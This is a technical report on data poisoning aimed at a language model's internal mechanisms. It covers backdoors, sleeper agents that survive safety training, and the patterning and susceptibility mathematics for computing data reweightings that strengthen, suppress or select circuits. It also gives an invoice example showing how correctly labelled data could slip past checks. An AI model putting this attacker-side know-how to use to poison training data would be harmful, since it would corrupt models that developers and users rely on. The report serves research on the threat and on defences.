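# Data poisoning aimed at a model's internal mechanisms, and how to defend against it

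## What data poisoning is, and what it means to aim it at a mechanism

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a machine-learning model's training data in order to change the trained model. The attacker may add, edit, relabel or remove examples, and doesn't need to modify the model directly. Most published attacks aim to produce a specific response, such as a wrong label on a particular image or a slanted answer to a particular question. Recent research on how training data shapes the structures inside a neural network suggests that an attack could also target the internal computation that produces the responses.

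### How a language model learns from data

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Training starts the parameters at random values. It then measures how bad the predictions are on a batch of data, adjusts every parameter slightly to improve them, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

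The measure of badness is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

ℓ(w) = −log p(y | x, w)

Here x is the preceding text, y the next token and w the parameters. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that the ideal loss to minimise would be an average over the true distribution of data, but nobody knows that distribution, so in practice training uses a finite sample. Data poisoning exploits this substitution, because anyone who supplies part of the sample helps determine the average that training minimises.

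Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Some of these datasets contain example answers, and others record which of two answers people preferred. Developers use the recorded preferences to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

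Small imbalances in such data can have large effects even when nobody intends harm. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements showing that people prefer the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. An attacker would rely on similar amplification of an imbalance they chose.

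### What an attacker can reach, and how to measure the result

The weakest plausible attacker is an ordinary user of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an attacker who can publish and interact online but has no access to the training code, the dataset or the model's parameters. The attacker also doesn't know which pages the developer will collect, so their influence on the final dataset is a matter of probability. Post-training data is mostly harder to reach from outside, but *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some of it is public, and that developers who learn from user feedback let users influence training. Attackers could systematically give positive ratings to a deployed model's biased answers.

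*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, compromised model. This report covers only data poisoning. Almost all the attacks in the review insert or substitute content. Poisoning by deletion has had little study, although removing data can also prevent a structure from forming in the model.

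Much of this literature concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed string or something looser, such as a topic or a style of syntax. Without the trigger, the model should perform like a clean one, so that ordinary testing raises no suspicion. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. Each study uses its own rule for what counts as an appearance, so success rates can be compared only between studies with comparable rules.

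The poisoning budget is how much of the training data an attacker must control. It can be given as a number of examples or as a share of the dataset, and a budget given in only one of these units can mislead about what happens at another scale. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that the same 250 documents could backdoor a model of 600 million parameters and one of 13 billion, even though the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data. For a different attack, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, which suggests that the share mattered rather than the number.

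Poisoning is older than language models. Early attacks on classifiers flipped the labels on some training examples, which lowered overall accuracy; *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from 2012. Fendley and colleagues date the first poisoning of a deep neural network to 2017, when Gu and colleagues digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training images to cause misclassifications of their choosing. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes later, subtler attacks that craft inputs whose internal representations collide with those of a target, so that the classifier misclassifies the target. By 2020 researchers were planting backdoors in language models by inserting words or characters, and later by changing syntax. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) recounts later research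 on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to carry hidden behaviour, which found that some backdoors survive standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What a mechanism is

A neural network learns how to turn input into output during training, without anyone writing the procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes trained parameters as implementing algorithms, with different parts of the network learning different steps. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting algorithms. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those algorithms after training.

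Good performance is weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which is not how a person would do it.

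The best-studied mechanism in language models is built from attention heads. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the text and update these lists layer by layer. An attention head is a unit within a layer. At each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and copies information from the high-scoring tokens into the current token's list. A circuit is a group of heads or other components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

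Take the induction circuit. Suppose a story introduces a character called Marta Kowalska and some pages later the name "Marta" comes up again. (For simplicity, treat each name as a single token.) The circuit predicts "Kowalska" in two steps:

1. At the first mention, a head in an early layer, the previous-token head, copies into the list for "Kowalska" a record that "Marta" came just before it.
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the current token against those records. The match is at "Kowalska", so the head copies that token forward and raises its probability of coming next.

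The rule depends on positions and repetition, so it works for a surname that never occurred in the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) give the general form of the rule, which is that induction heads raise the probability of B after a sequence of the form A B … A. Researchers regard these heads as critical to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input.

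The circuit is a natural test case for shaping a model's internals through data because it forms in response to a recognisable pattern, repeated pairs of tokens. Researchers can also score how strongly a head behaves like an induction head without judging the quality of the model's answers, so they can measure whether the data has strengthened or weakened the circuit.

### Aiming at a response or at a computation

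In output-targeted poisoning, the attacker aims to make the model produce a chosen response. The attacker usually adds examples of that response to the training data, often paired with a trigger, and the model learns to imitate them. In mechanism-targeted poisoning, this report's term for an attack with no settled name in the literature, the attacker aims to produce, strengthen or suppress a chosen internal structure. This changes which computation the model learns, and the attacker's examples may all be correctly labelled.

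In a hypothetical example, a company trains a classifier to approve or hold incoming invoices. The correct rule is to approve an invoice if the supplier is on the company's register. In the training data, every invoice from a registered supplier happens to carry an order number, and no other invoice does, so the rule "approve if there is an order number" also fits the data perfectly.

| Invoice | In the training data? | Register rule | Order-number rule |
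|---|---|---|---|
| Registered supplier, order number | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Unregistered supplier, no order number | Yes | Hold | Hold |
| Registered supplier, no order number | No | Approve | Hold |
| Unregistered supplier, order number | No | Hold | Approve |

A fraudster wants the classifier to learn the order-number rule. An output-targeted attack adds invoices from unregistered suppliers that have order numbers and are labelled "approve". A clerk who checked them against the register would notice that the labels are wrong. A mechanism-targeted attack uses only genuine invoices from registered suppliers, all correctly labelled "approve", but favours those where the supplier's name is hard to read and the order number is clear. Both rules still give the right answer on every example. However, the register rule is now harder to learn, so the classifier is more likely to learn the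 order-number rule instead.

Nothing in the second dataset is false, so it passes a check for false labels. The resulting model also passes a test on held-back invoices from the same source, because the two rules agree on all of them. An out-of-distribution test, which uses a kind of input missing from training, would expose the problem. In this case, that input is an invoice with an order number from an unregistered supplier.

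But the fraudster depends on that same gap. If the company's own data had included a fair number of such invoices, correctly held, the order-number rule would have increased the loss and training would have pushed against it. This kind of mechanism-targeted attack needs a gap where the data doesn't determine which computation the model learns. The elephant and fish examples suggest that such gaps are common in ordinary datasets, though not necessarily where an attacker would want them.

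Mechanism-targeted attacks are easy to confuse with clean-label attacks, whose poisoned examples a human judge would consider correctly labelled. Clean labels are a property of the data, whereas the distinction between targeting outputs and targeting mechanisms concerns the attacker's aim. The colliding-representation attacks on classifiers manipulate internals, but only to get one target misclassified, so they remain output-targeted. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because any attack that changes a model's behaviour must change something inside it, and an attacker who plants a mechanism presumably wants it for what it will eventually do. It is still useful because it changes what a defender can look for, since a mechanism-targeted dataset need not contain any examples of the harm.

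### What exists so far

Each component of a mechanism-targeted attack has been shown to work, but only separately. The most direct evidence comes from *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which describes how to calculate the changes to training data that would produce a chosen internal change. In a language model of 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet strengthened the induction circuit or almost entirely prevented it from forming by reweighting the tokens that drive it. They also ran an experiment close to the invoice case, in which models learned to label strings of brackets and two rules both fit the training data. After they added strings that both rules label identically, all 100 retrained models learned the cruder rule. Chen and colleagues, using a different method on models of up to 160 million parameters, sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads by repeating or removing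 at most 10% of the training samples. The heads ended up about equally strong either way, which suggests that a circuit useful across much of the data is hard to suppress permanently.

These researchers worked at small scale, on their own models and with full control of the data. Wang and colleagues have since applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, but for a benign purpose (reducing its bias towards length and formatting), and they targeted a set of benchmark losses rather than a chosen circuit.

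The nearest published attack is *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which calculates small edits to existing training examples to push a model towards a chosen output without ever demonstrating it. A mechanism-targeted attack would also avoid a visible demonstration, but *Infusion* still aims at outputs. In 2,000 experiments on an image classifier, with 100 of 45,000 training images edited (about 0.2%), the probability of the chosen wrong label rose every time. The rate at which that label became the classifier's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. The language-model results are preliminary, and the method did best at amplifying behaviour the model had already learned.

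Patterning rests on susceptibilities, which measure how fast a property of a model's internals changes as the training data shifts slightly. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published attack that uses them. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, lists what researchers have done with susceptibilities so far, and none of it is an attack: separating functional modules in a small transformer, grouping tokens, following structure over training, and finding data that produces a desired structural change. The lack of published attacks is fairly weak reassurance, since the first patterning experiments date only from January 2026, and Chen and colleagues concede that attribution tools like theirs could in theory be used for targeted poisoning. A better reason to doubt the threat is that a planted structure is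 useful to an attacker only if it does harm, and Wang and Murfet say the link between the internal quantities they steer and a model's downstream behaviour needs further study.

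## Calculating which training data builds a given internal structure

Wang and Murfet describe patterning as the reverse of interpretability, because it starts with a structure and works back to the training data. They measure how the structure responds to many small changes in the data, then invert the measured relationship to calculate which changes would produce a given structure. The technique for measuring these responses comes from *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a standard method from physics in which researchers apply a weak field to a material and infer its internal structure from the response.

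### Measuring one component

Training ends at a single setting of the parameters, w*. To learn how the network works there, the method also considers nearby settings that predict almost as well. It gives every setting w a probability:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) π(w)

L(w) is the average loss over the data distribution, n is the number of training examples, and π(w) is the prior, which represents how probable w was considered before any data. The constant β controls how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. The result is a posterior distribution. If β is 1 and L is the loss on the actual training set, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which describes what someone should believe about the parameters after seeing the data. Exploring the whole parameter space of a real network is infeasible, so researchers choose a prior that keeps w close to w*.

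Wang and Murfet look at a cloud of parameter settings because they hypothesize that its shape carries information about the algorithm inside the network. Some changes to the parameters make no difference to the outputs, and others do no harm as long as a matching change happens elsewhere. Which changes are harmless, and therefore what shape the cloud has, should depend on the algorithm.

An observable is any function of the parameters that measures something of interest. To measure a component such as an attention head, split w into the head's own parameters, v, and all the others, u, and define

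φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The δ term fixes everything outside the head at its trained value, u*. The bracket is the extra loss from moving the head's parameters. The average of φ_C over the posterior, written ⟨φ_C⟩, measures how tightly the data constrains the head. Wang and Murfet collect these averages, one per component, into a list μ, which they use to describe the model's internal structure.

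### How the measurement responds to data

Now mix some new data into the training distribution q. If the new data has distribution q′ and makes up a share h of the total, the mixture is q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′. The susceptibility of φ is the rate at which its average changes as h moves away from zero:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Baker and colleagues estimated how each attention head in a small language model would respond if its general text corpus shifted towards GitHub code or legal text.

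Computing the derivative directly would mean recalculating the posterior for many slightly different datasets. A standard result, known in both physics and Bayesian statistics, makes that unnecessary:

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL], where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

L′(w) is the average loss on the new data. The covariance appears because mixing in the new data multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). This shifts probability towards settings that do better on the new data than on the old, and away from settings that do worse. The average of φ moves only if the two groups have different values of φ, and the covariance measures that difference. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL, and differentiating the normalising constant adds nβ⟨ΔL⟩. Together they give −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), and dividing by nβ leaves the covariance with a minus sign.

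As a toy example, suppose the posterior contains only two settings, P and Q, which are equally likely. At P, φ is 1 and the loss on the new data is 0.1 higher than on the old. At Q, φ is 3 and the loss on the new data is 0.1 lower. The average of φ is 2 and the covariance is −0.1, so χ is 0.1. With nβ = 30, replacing 1% of the data should raise the average of φ by 30 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.03. Recalculating the probabilities exactly gives an average of 2.03, as predicted.

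For a real network, researchers estimate the covariance by sampling near the trained weights. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to each ordinary gradient step and pulls the parameters back towards w*. If the observable concerns one head, only that head's parameters move. For each sample, the researcher records the head's extra loss and the loss on each data example being studied, then calculates the covariance between the head's extra loss and each example's loss across the samples. In their language-model experiments, Wang and Murfet used four sampling runs of 300 draws each.

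The sampling has known weaknesses. It uses the training set in place of the unknown data distribution, which is justified only in the limit of large samples. Wang and colleagues add that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that never vanishes, and that the usual convergence guarantees rest on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks.

### The response matrix

The new data need not be a whole corpus. It can be a single token y in a context x, and then the susceptibility is

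χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. These per-token values combine simply: the susceptibility to any new dataset is the average of the per-token susceptibilities over that dataset. Someone who has measured the individual tokens can therefore predict, to first order, the effect of any reweighting of them.

Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign of each value after subtracting the head's average. If the value is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head normally helps predict it. If the value is positive, such changes make the token more likely, so the head apparently lowers its probability.

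The response matrix puts all of this in one table, with a row for each component and a column for each token. Wang and Murfet's small language model has 16 attention heads, so its matrix has 16 rows and a very large number of columns.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show why such a table might reveal structure. The magnet is a 20 × 20 grid of spins, each of which tends to align with its neighbours, and a wall separates two of its three regions. They measured how six spins covaried with the total magnetisation of each region. Every spin covaried most with its own region (about 25 to 41), and spins on one side of the wall barely covaried with the region on the other side (0 to 1), so the layout could be inferred from the table alone. In a neural network, components take the place of regions and data examples replace individual spins.

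### Running the measurements backwards

Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of the data samples, and dμ the resulting list of changes to the internal measurements. Ignoring the constant nβ, the response matrix connects them:

dμ = χ dh

To go the other way, choose the internal change and solve for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

This is the patterning equation. χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that also works when a matrix isn't square or some changes are impossible. There are usually far more data samples than internal measurements, so many different data shifts would produce the same internal change. The pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The shift that touches the fewest documents is closer to what an outside attacker would want, but it is not the one the pseudo-inverse picks. Because many shifts produce the same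 change, a given internal target also doesn't leave one characteristic signature in the data for a defender to look for.

A singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does. It breaks the matrix into modes:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern in the data, v, to a combination of internal measurements, u. Shifting the data by one unit along v changes the internals by σ units along u. The pseudo-inverse runs each link in the other direction, so one unit of change along u takes a shift of 1/σ along v:

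dh = Σ (1/σ)(u · dμ)v, summed over modes with σ > 0

Suppose a model has three structures, A, B and C, each linked to its own data pattern, and the response matrix is diag(2, 0.5, 0). A unit change in A requires a data shift of 0.5, and a unit change in B requires a shift of 2. No shift in this data changes C, because its row contains only zeros.

The answer for B is doubtful because the equation assumes small shifts, and 2 is not small. If the shift is a share of the training distribution, it cannot exceed 1, so no possible dataset corresponds to a shift of 2. An attacker who wanted only a twentieth of the change in B would need a shift of 0.1, where the approximation is more likely to hold.

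Measurement error makes the problem worse for weakly linked structures. If sampling noise made C's response look like 0.01 when it was really zero, the equation would give a shift of 100 that had no effect on C. Wang and colleagues cite Elliott and Murfet's warning that a good estimate of χ can still give a poor estimate of χ†. The standard fix, ridge regularisation, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r) for a small constant r, which limits how large the shift for a weak link can get. Wang and colleagues used the unregularised version and did not check whether regularisation would have changed their results.

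| | Structure A | Structure B | Structure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True response to a unit data shift | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Data shift prescribed for a unit change | 0.5 | 2 | None works |
| Same, if noise makes C's response look like 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| Same, with ridge regularisation (r = 0.01) | 0.50 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

The strength of the link also matters for real structures. In Wang and Murfet's language model, the dominant mode explains about 96% of the variance in the response matrix, and the mode associated with the induction circuit explains about 2%. Variance is proportional to σ², so a change along the induction mode should require a data shift roughly 6.5 times larger than an equal change along the dominant mode.

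In practice, the equation becomes a weight for each training example. Wang and colleagues give example j the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Apart from a correction for overlap between the measurements, this compares the example's column of the response matrix with the target. Examples that push the internals towards the target gain weight, examples that push against it lose weight, and the rest keep a weight of 1.

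### Choosing between two solutions that fit equally well

The equation can be used to change the strength of a circuit or to influence which of two algorithms a model learns when both fit the training data, as with the two rules for approving invoices. The second use relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly a solution constrains the parameters.

To define it, let vol(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with each setting weighted by the prior. The LLC records how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance halves:

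λ(w*) = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], as ε → 0

If the loss depends on a single parameter as w², halving the tolerance shrinks the allowed interval by a factor of √2, so the LLC is 1/2. If it depends on the parameter as w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and the LLC is 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A model with d parameters that all behave like w² has an LLC of d/2, but neural networks can have a much lower LLC because many changes to their parameters barely affect the loss.

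The LLC is closely related to the component measurement, ⟨φ_C⟩. Researchers estimate the LLC as nβ times the average extra loss when all the parameters vary near w*, and ⟨φ_C⟩ is the same average when only one component's parameters vary.

Singular learning theory, the mathematics of models with many harmless parameter changes, connects the LLC to what a Bayesian learner prefers. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy:

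F = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n + smaller terms

L_n is the average loss on the n training examples. For two solutions A and B, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is then approximately

n[L_n(B) − L_n(A)] + [λ(B) − λ(A)] log n

When the losses are equal, only the LLC term is left, so the solution with the lower LLC is more probable. Wang and Murfet studied this on a bracket-labelling task with 200,000 training strings, which makes log n about 12.2. Ignoring the smaller terms, an LLC lower by 1 gives odds of about 200,000 to 1, and an LLC lower by a half gives about 450 to 1.

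A difference in loss soon outweighs this preference, because the formula multiplies loss by n and the LLC by only log n. Suppose the wrong rule's LLC is lower by 1, but the two rules disagree on a few training examples. If a model using the wrong rule gives the correct label a probability of 1% on each, every such example adds 4.6 to its total loss. Three of them add 13.8, which is more than the 12.2 advantage from the lower LLC. This is an idealised calculation, and a real network might memorise the three examples and keep the wrong rule. But it suggests that a defender who can guess which rules are in competition could steer training away from the wrong one with a small number of examples that separate them.

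An attacker whose data contains no such examples can work on the LLC term instead, because changing the data distribution changes the LLC of each solution. In the bracket task, the Nested rule accepts a string only if every bracket closes in the proper order, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The training set leaves out the strings on which the rules disagree. Wang and Murfet took models that had learned each rule and built a response matrix with two rows. One row records how upweighting each training string would change the LLC of Nested, and the other does the same for Equal-Count. To favour Nested, the target is to lower its LLC and raise that of Equal-Count. If the two rows are uncorrelated and similar in size, the patterning equation reduces to

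dh ∝ χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested)

Each string gains or loses weight according to the gap between its two susceptibilities. Reversing the sign favours Equal-Count, the cruder rule.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older way to estimate the effect of training data, and *Infusion* relies on them. They start from the trained parameters w* alone, without a cloud of alternatives. If training example z gets slightly more weight, the parameters move in proportion to

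−H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(w*)

The gradient ∇ℓ_z gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter, and its negative is the direction that reduces that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data limits the change, so the parameters move further in directions where the loss curves gently.

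A related formula covers editing an example instead of reweighting it. If the content of z changes by a small amount δ, the parameters move by approximately

Δw ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇_z∇_w ℓ_z(w*)] δ

The bracket describes how the example's pull on the parameters changes with its content. To predict the effect on any measurement f of the model, multiply by the gradient of f:

Δf ≈ ∇f(w*)ᵀ Δw

Rosser and colleagues search for the edits, within a size limit, that increase Δf most. Their f measures how likely the model is to give the chosen output. Patterning, as published, reweights existing examples or adds more of the kinds that the calculation favours, but does not edit the content of existing examples.

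Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss around w* curves upwards in every direction, the susceptibility equals the influence function divided by nβ, plus smaller corrections. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition because their loss is flat in some directions. H then has no inverse, so the classical formula can't be used, but the covariance is still defined. Rosser and colleagues deal with this by approximating H and adding a small constant to it (damping), and they cite earlier work finding that influence functions are often inaccurate for modern networks.

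Both methods can target either outputs or internals, although they are usually contrasted on this point. An influence function can use any differentiable target f, such as a score for how strongly a head behaves like an induction head. Patterning can target outputs, as Wang and colleagues did with benchmark losses.

However, the classical formula can't handle one important target, the extra loss L(w) − L(w*), because its gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. With this target as f, the predicted influence of every training example is therefore zero. The covariance includes smaller effects that the formula omits, some of which depend on third derivatives of the loss. Since the LLC and the component measurements both use this extra loss, someone who wants to steer them needs susceptibilities or something similar.

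### Where the assumptions could fail

The equations describe infinitesimal shifts, but any useful intervention is finite. In the toy case with two settings, if new data replaced half of the training distribution instead of 1%, the linear prediction for the average of φ would be 3.5, which is impossible because φ is never above 3. The exact answer is 2.9, so the linear prediction has the correct direction but overestimates the change.

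Practical interventions have gone well outside the linear range. Wang and colleagues calculate that the changes they targeted were about as large as the benchmark losses themselves, and 5.3% of their training examples received negative weights under one target and 18.1% under another. They say that the theory supplied only a direction, and that they found by experiment that this direction remained useful at that strength. In the bracket task, one of Wang and Murfet's two modified datasets lowered LLCs it was designed to raise, although the models still shifted towards the intended rule. A partial remedy is to measure the response again partway through a planned shift. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the definition of susceptibility to data distributions other than the one used in training, so a researcher could check whether the slope has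 changed.

A more basic limit is that a susceptibility describes a structure the model already has. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, expect the response to a pattern to be close to zero until the model has developed a structure sensitive to it. Wang and Murfet measured the induction circuit in a finished model, and the bracket rules in models that had already learned them. They also produced a new grouping of tokens in a model's responses, but chose the data by hand. So researchers have used the patterning equation to strengthen, suppress and select structures, but not yet to design one that no model had shown before. An attacker would probably need a working example of a mechanism before they could calculate how to plant it.

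The theory also describes Bayesian sampling, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Susceptibilities also describe small changes around a finished model, but Wang and Murfet retrain the model from random parameters, so it could end up with very different ones. Their experiments are evidence that the approach can work despite both problems, at least in small models.

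Truong (November 2026) studied a related question by actually continuing training after a disturbance, using a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. The disturbance tripled the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, for 200 steps. Truong continued training from each of 114 checkpoints (saved states of the network) three times with the disturbance and three times without. Leaving aside differences between whole training runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation in response after 500 steps, and randomness in the continued training accounted for the rest. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share was 53%. A network's response to a disturbance is therefore repeatable, but it gets harder to measure reliably as training continues.

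Truong then tried to infer that property from fifteen statistics of the checkpoints' weights, internal representations and optimisation. Within a training run, the statistics helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly. Across runs, they appeared to improve the matching of checkpoints with similar responses by 16.1%. However, 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the distinctive part of the statistics between runs, did at least as well.

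An attacker would face a similar problem, since they would measure their own model and hope that the results applied to someone else's training run. This finding warrants caution, because Truong disturbed the optimiser instead of the data and did not test susceptibilities. The test could also reliably detect only signals about 7.7 times stronger than the one the statistics appeared to carry. Other evidence suggests that results can transfer between models. Wang and Murfet report that the response matrix separates out the induction circuit consistently across random seeds, and the example weights that Wang and colleagues calculated on one model also worked on larger and smaller models from the same family.

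Finally, the measurement has to track the mechanism the attacker cares about. The best evidence that it can do so comes from Gordon and colleagues, who measured responses to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Grouping tokens with similar responses gave 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that open sentences and exponents in mathematical expressions. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, another technique for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts. Their explanation is that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons produce similar responses. But each token follows its context for several reasons at once, so its measured response mixes the responses to several patterns.

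Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their induction mode captures the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, and that the matching data pattern is really the difference between induction patterns and word endings. Anyone who pushes along that mode to change the induction circuit will also change other parts of the model. The component measurement also records only how the loss depends on a head's parameters, not what the head does. Baker and colleagues compared their signs with an established way of finding neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, and found no simple relation. An attacker or defender would therefore need to test the mechanism separately, as the direct scores for induction heads do.

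## Experiments that steered a model's internals through its data

The patterning equation predicts which data should strengthen or weaken a structure, but only retraining can show whether the structure changes. Wang and Murfet retrained two kinds of small model on modified data. With Donoway, they later applied patterning to reward models, and other researchers have tried related interventions on image classifiers and language models. The results are strongest where the model already tended to develop the targeted structure or behaviour.

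### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet used a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They measured how every head responded to each token in a large sample of the training text, then reduced each token's 16 measurements to a single score along the induction mode. Tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as "Kowalska" after the second "Marta", tend to have strongly negative scores.

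They then trained new models from scratch and multiplied the loss on the strongly negative tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. With a weight of 0, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. They trained four models for each setting, each with a different random seed.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' response to repeated pairs was about a tenth of its normal size. With weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed sooner and its heads had higher prefix-matching scores, which measure how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Models trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads, which perform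 the first step of the circuit, followed a similar pattern.

Removing the signal from repeated pairs also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The models trained with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original data, so even strengthening the circuit made the model slightly worse overall.

These results look stronger than those of Chen and colleagues, who found that induction heads ended up about equally strong whether they repeated or removed the relevant samples. This is probably because Chen and colleagues changed at most 10% of the samples, whereas Wang and Murfet's weight of 0 applied to every strongly marked token for the whole run. Wang and Murfet also trained for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally appears, so the effect they saw was more than a brief delay. But an outside attacker can't remove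 repetition from the web, so they would probably get the weaker effect.

It is also unclear how much the calculation contributed. Researchers already knew that repeated pairs drive the induction circuit, and a simple search could have picked out those tokens, but the experiment did not compare the calculation with such a search. The experiment confirms that the measurements point to the right data here, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for a circuit nobody understood.

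### Choosing which bracket rule a model learns

The bracket task is a better test of that, because nobody knew in advance which strings would favour one rule over the other. The training strings have up to 40 brackets, and half are correctly nested. None has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which is the only case where Nested and the cruder Equal-Count rule disagree. Wang and Murfet used such strings as an out-of-distribution test. A model that follows Nested rejects them all and scores 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all and scores 0.

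They started from 30 models that Li and colleagues had trained, some close to the Nested rule and others close to the Equal-Count rule. For a random sample of 1,024 training strings, they measured how extra weight on each string would change the LLC of the three models closest to each rule. Then they looked at the strings whose effects differed most between the two groups.

Two recognisable types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and based on the measurements, they were predicted to raise the LLC of Nested. "Almost equal" strings, which were predicted to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, have opening and closing bracket totals that differ by two, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets along most of their length. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each type, replaced ordinary incorrect strings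 with them, and trained 100 models on each modified dataset. The two rules agree on the label of every added string.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLCs | Measured effect on the LLCs | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise Nested | Nested rose, Equal-Count barely changed | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise Equal-Count | Both fell, Nested by much more | 0.497 |

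The first dataset worked as planned. Most models trained on the original data learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested, but all 100 models trained on the modified data learned Equal-Count.

The second dataset moved models towards Nested, as intended, but by lowering the LLCs of both rules, Nested's more than Equal-Count's. It was meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, the cruder rule, and so make that rule less attractive. Either change favours Nested because the preference between two solutions with equal loss depends only on the difference between their LLCs. If both rules start with an LLC of 20, raising Equal-Count's to 22 gives Nested an advantage of 2, and so does lowering Equal-Count's to 19 and Nested's to 17.

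Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear prediction, which is plausible because they replaced about a third of the training set. Their dataset also departed from the calculation, which could have mattered. The calculation ranked a sample of strings, and people then decided what the top-ranked ones had in common. On this side of the ranking, the most extreme strings were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet built the dataset from incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. An attacker who used the same procedure might get the intended behaviour without understanding why, which would make it hard to predict whether the attack would work on another model.

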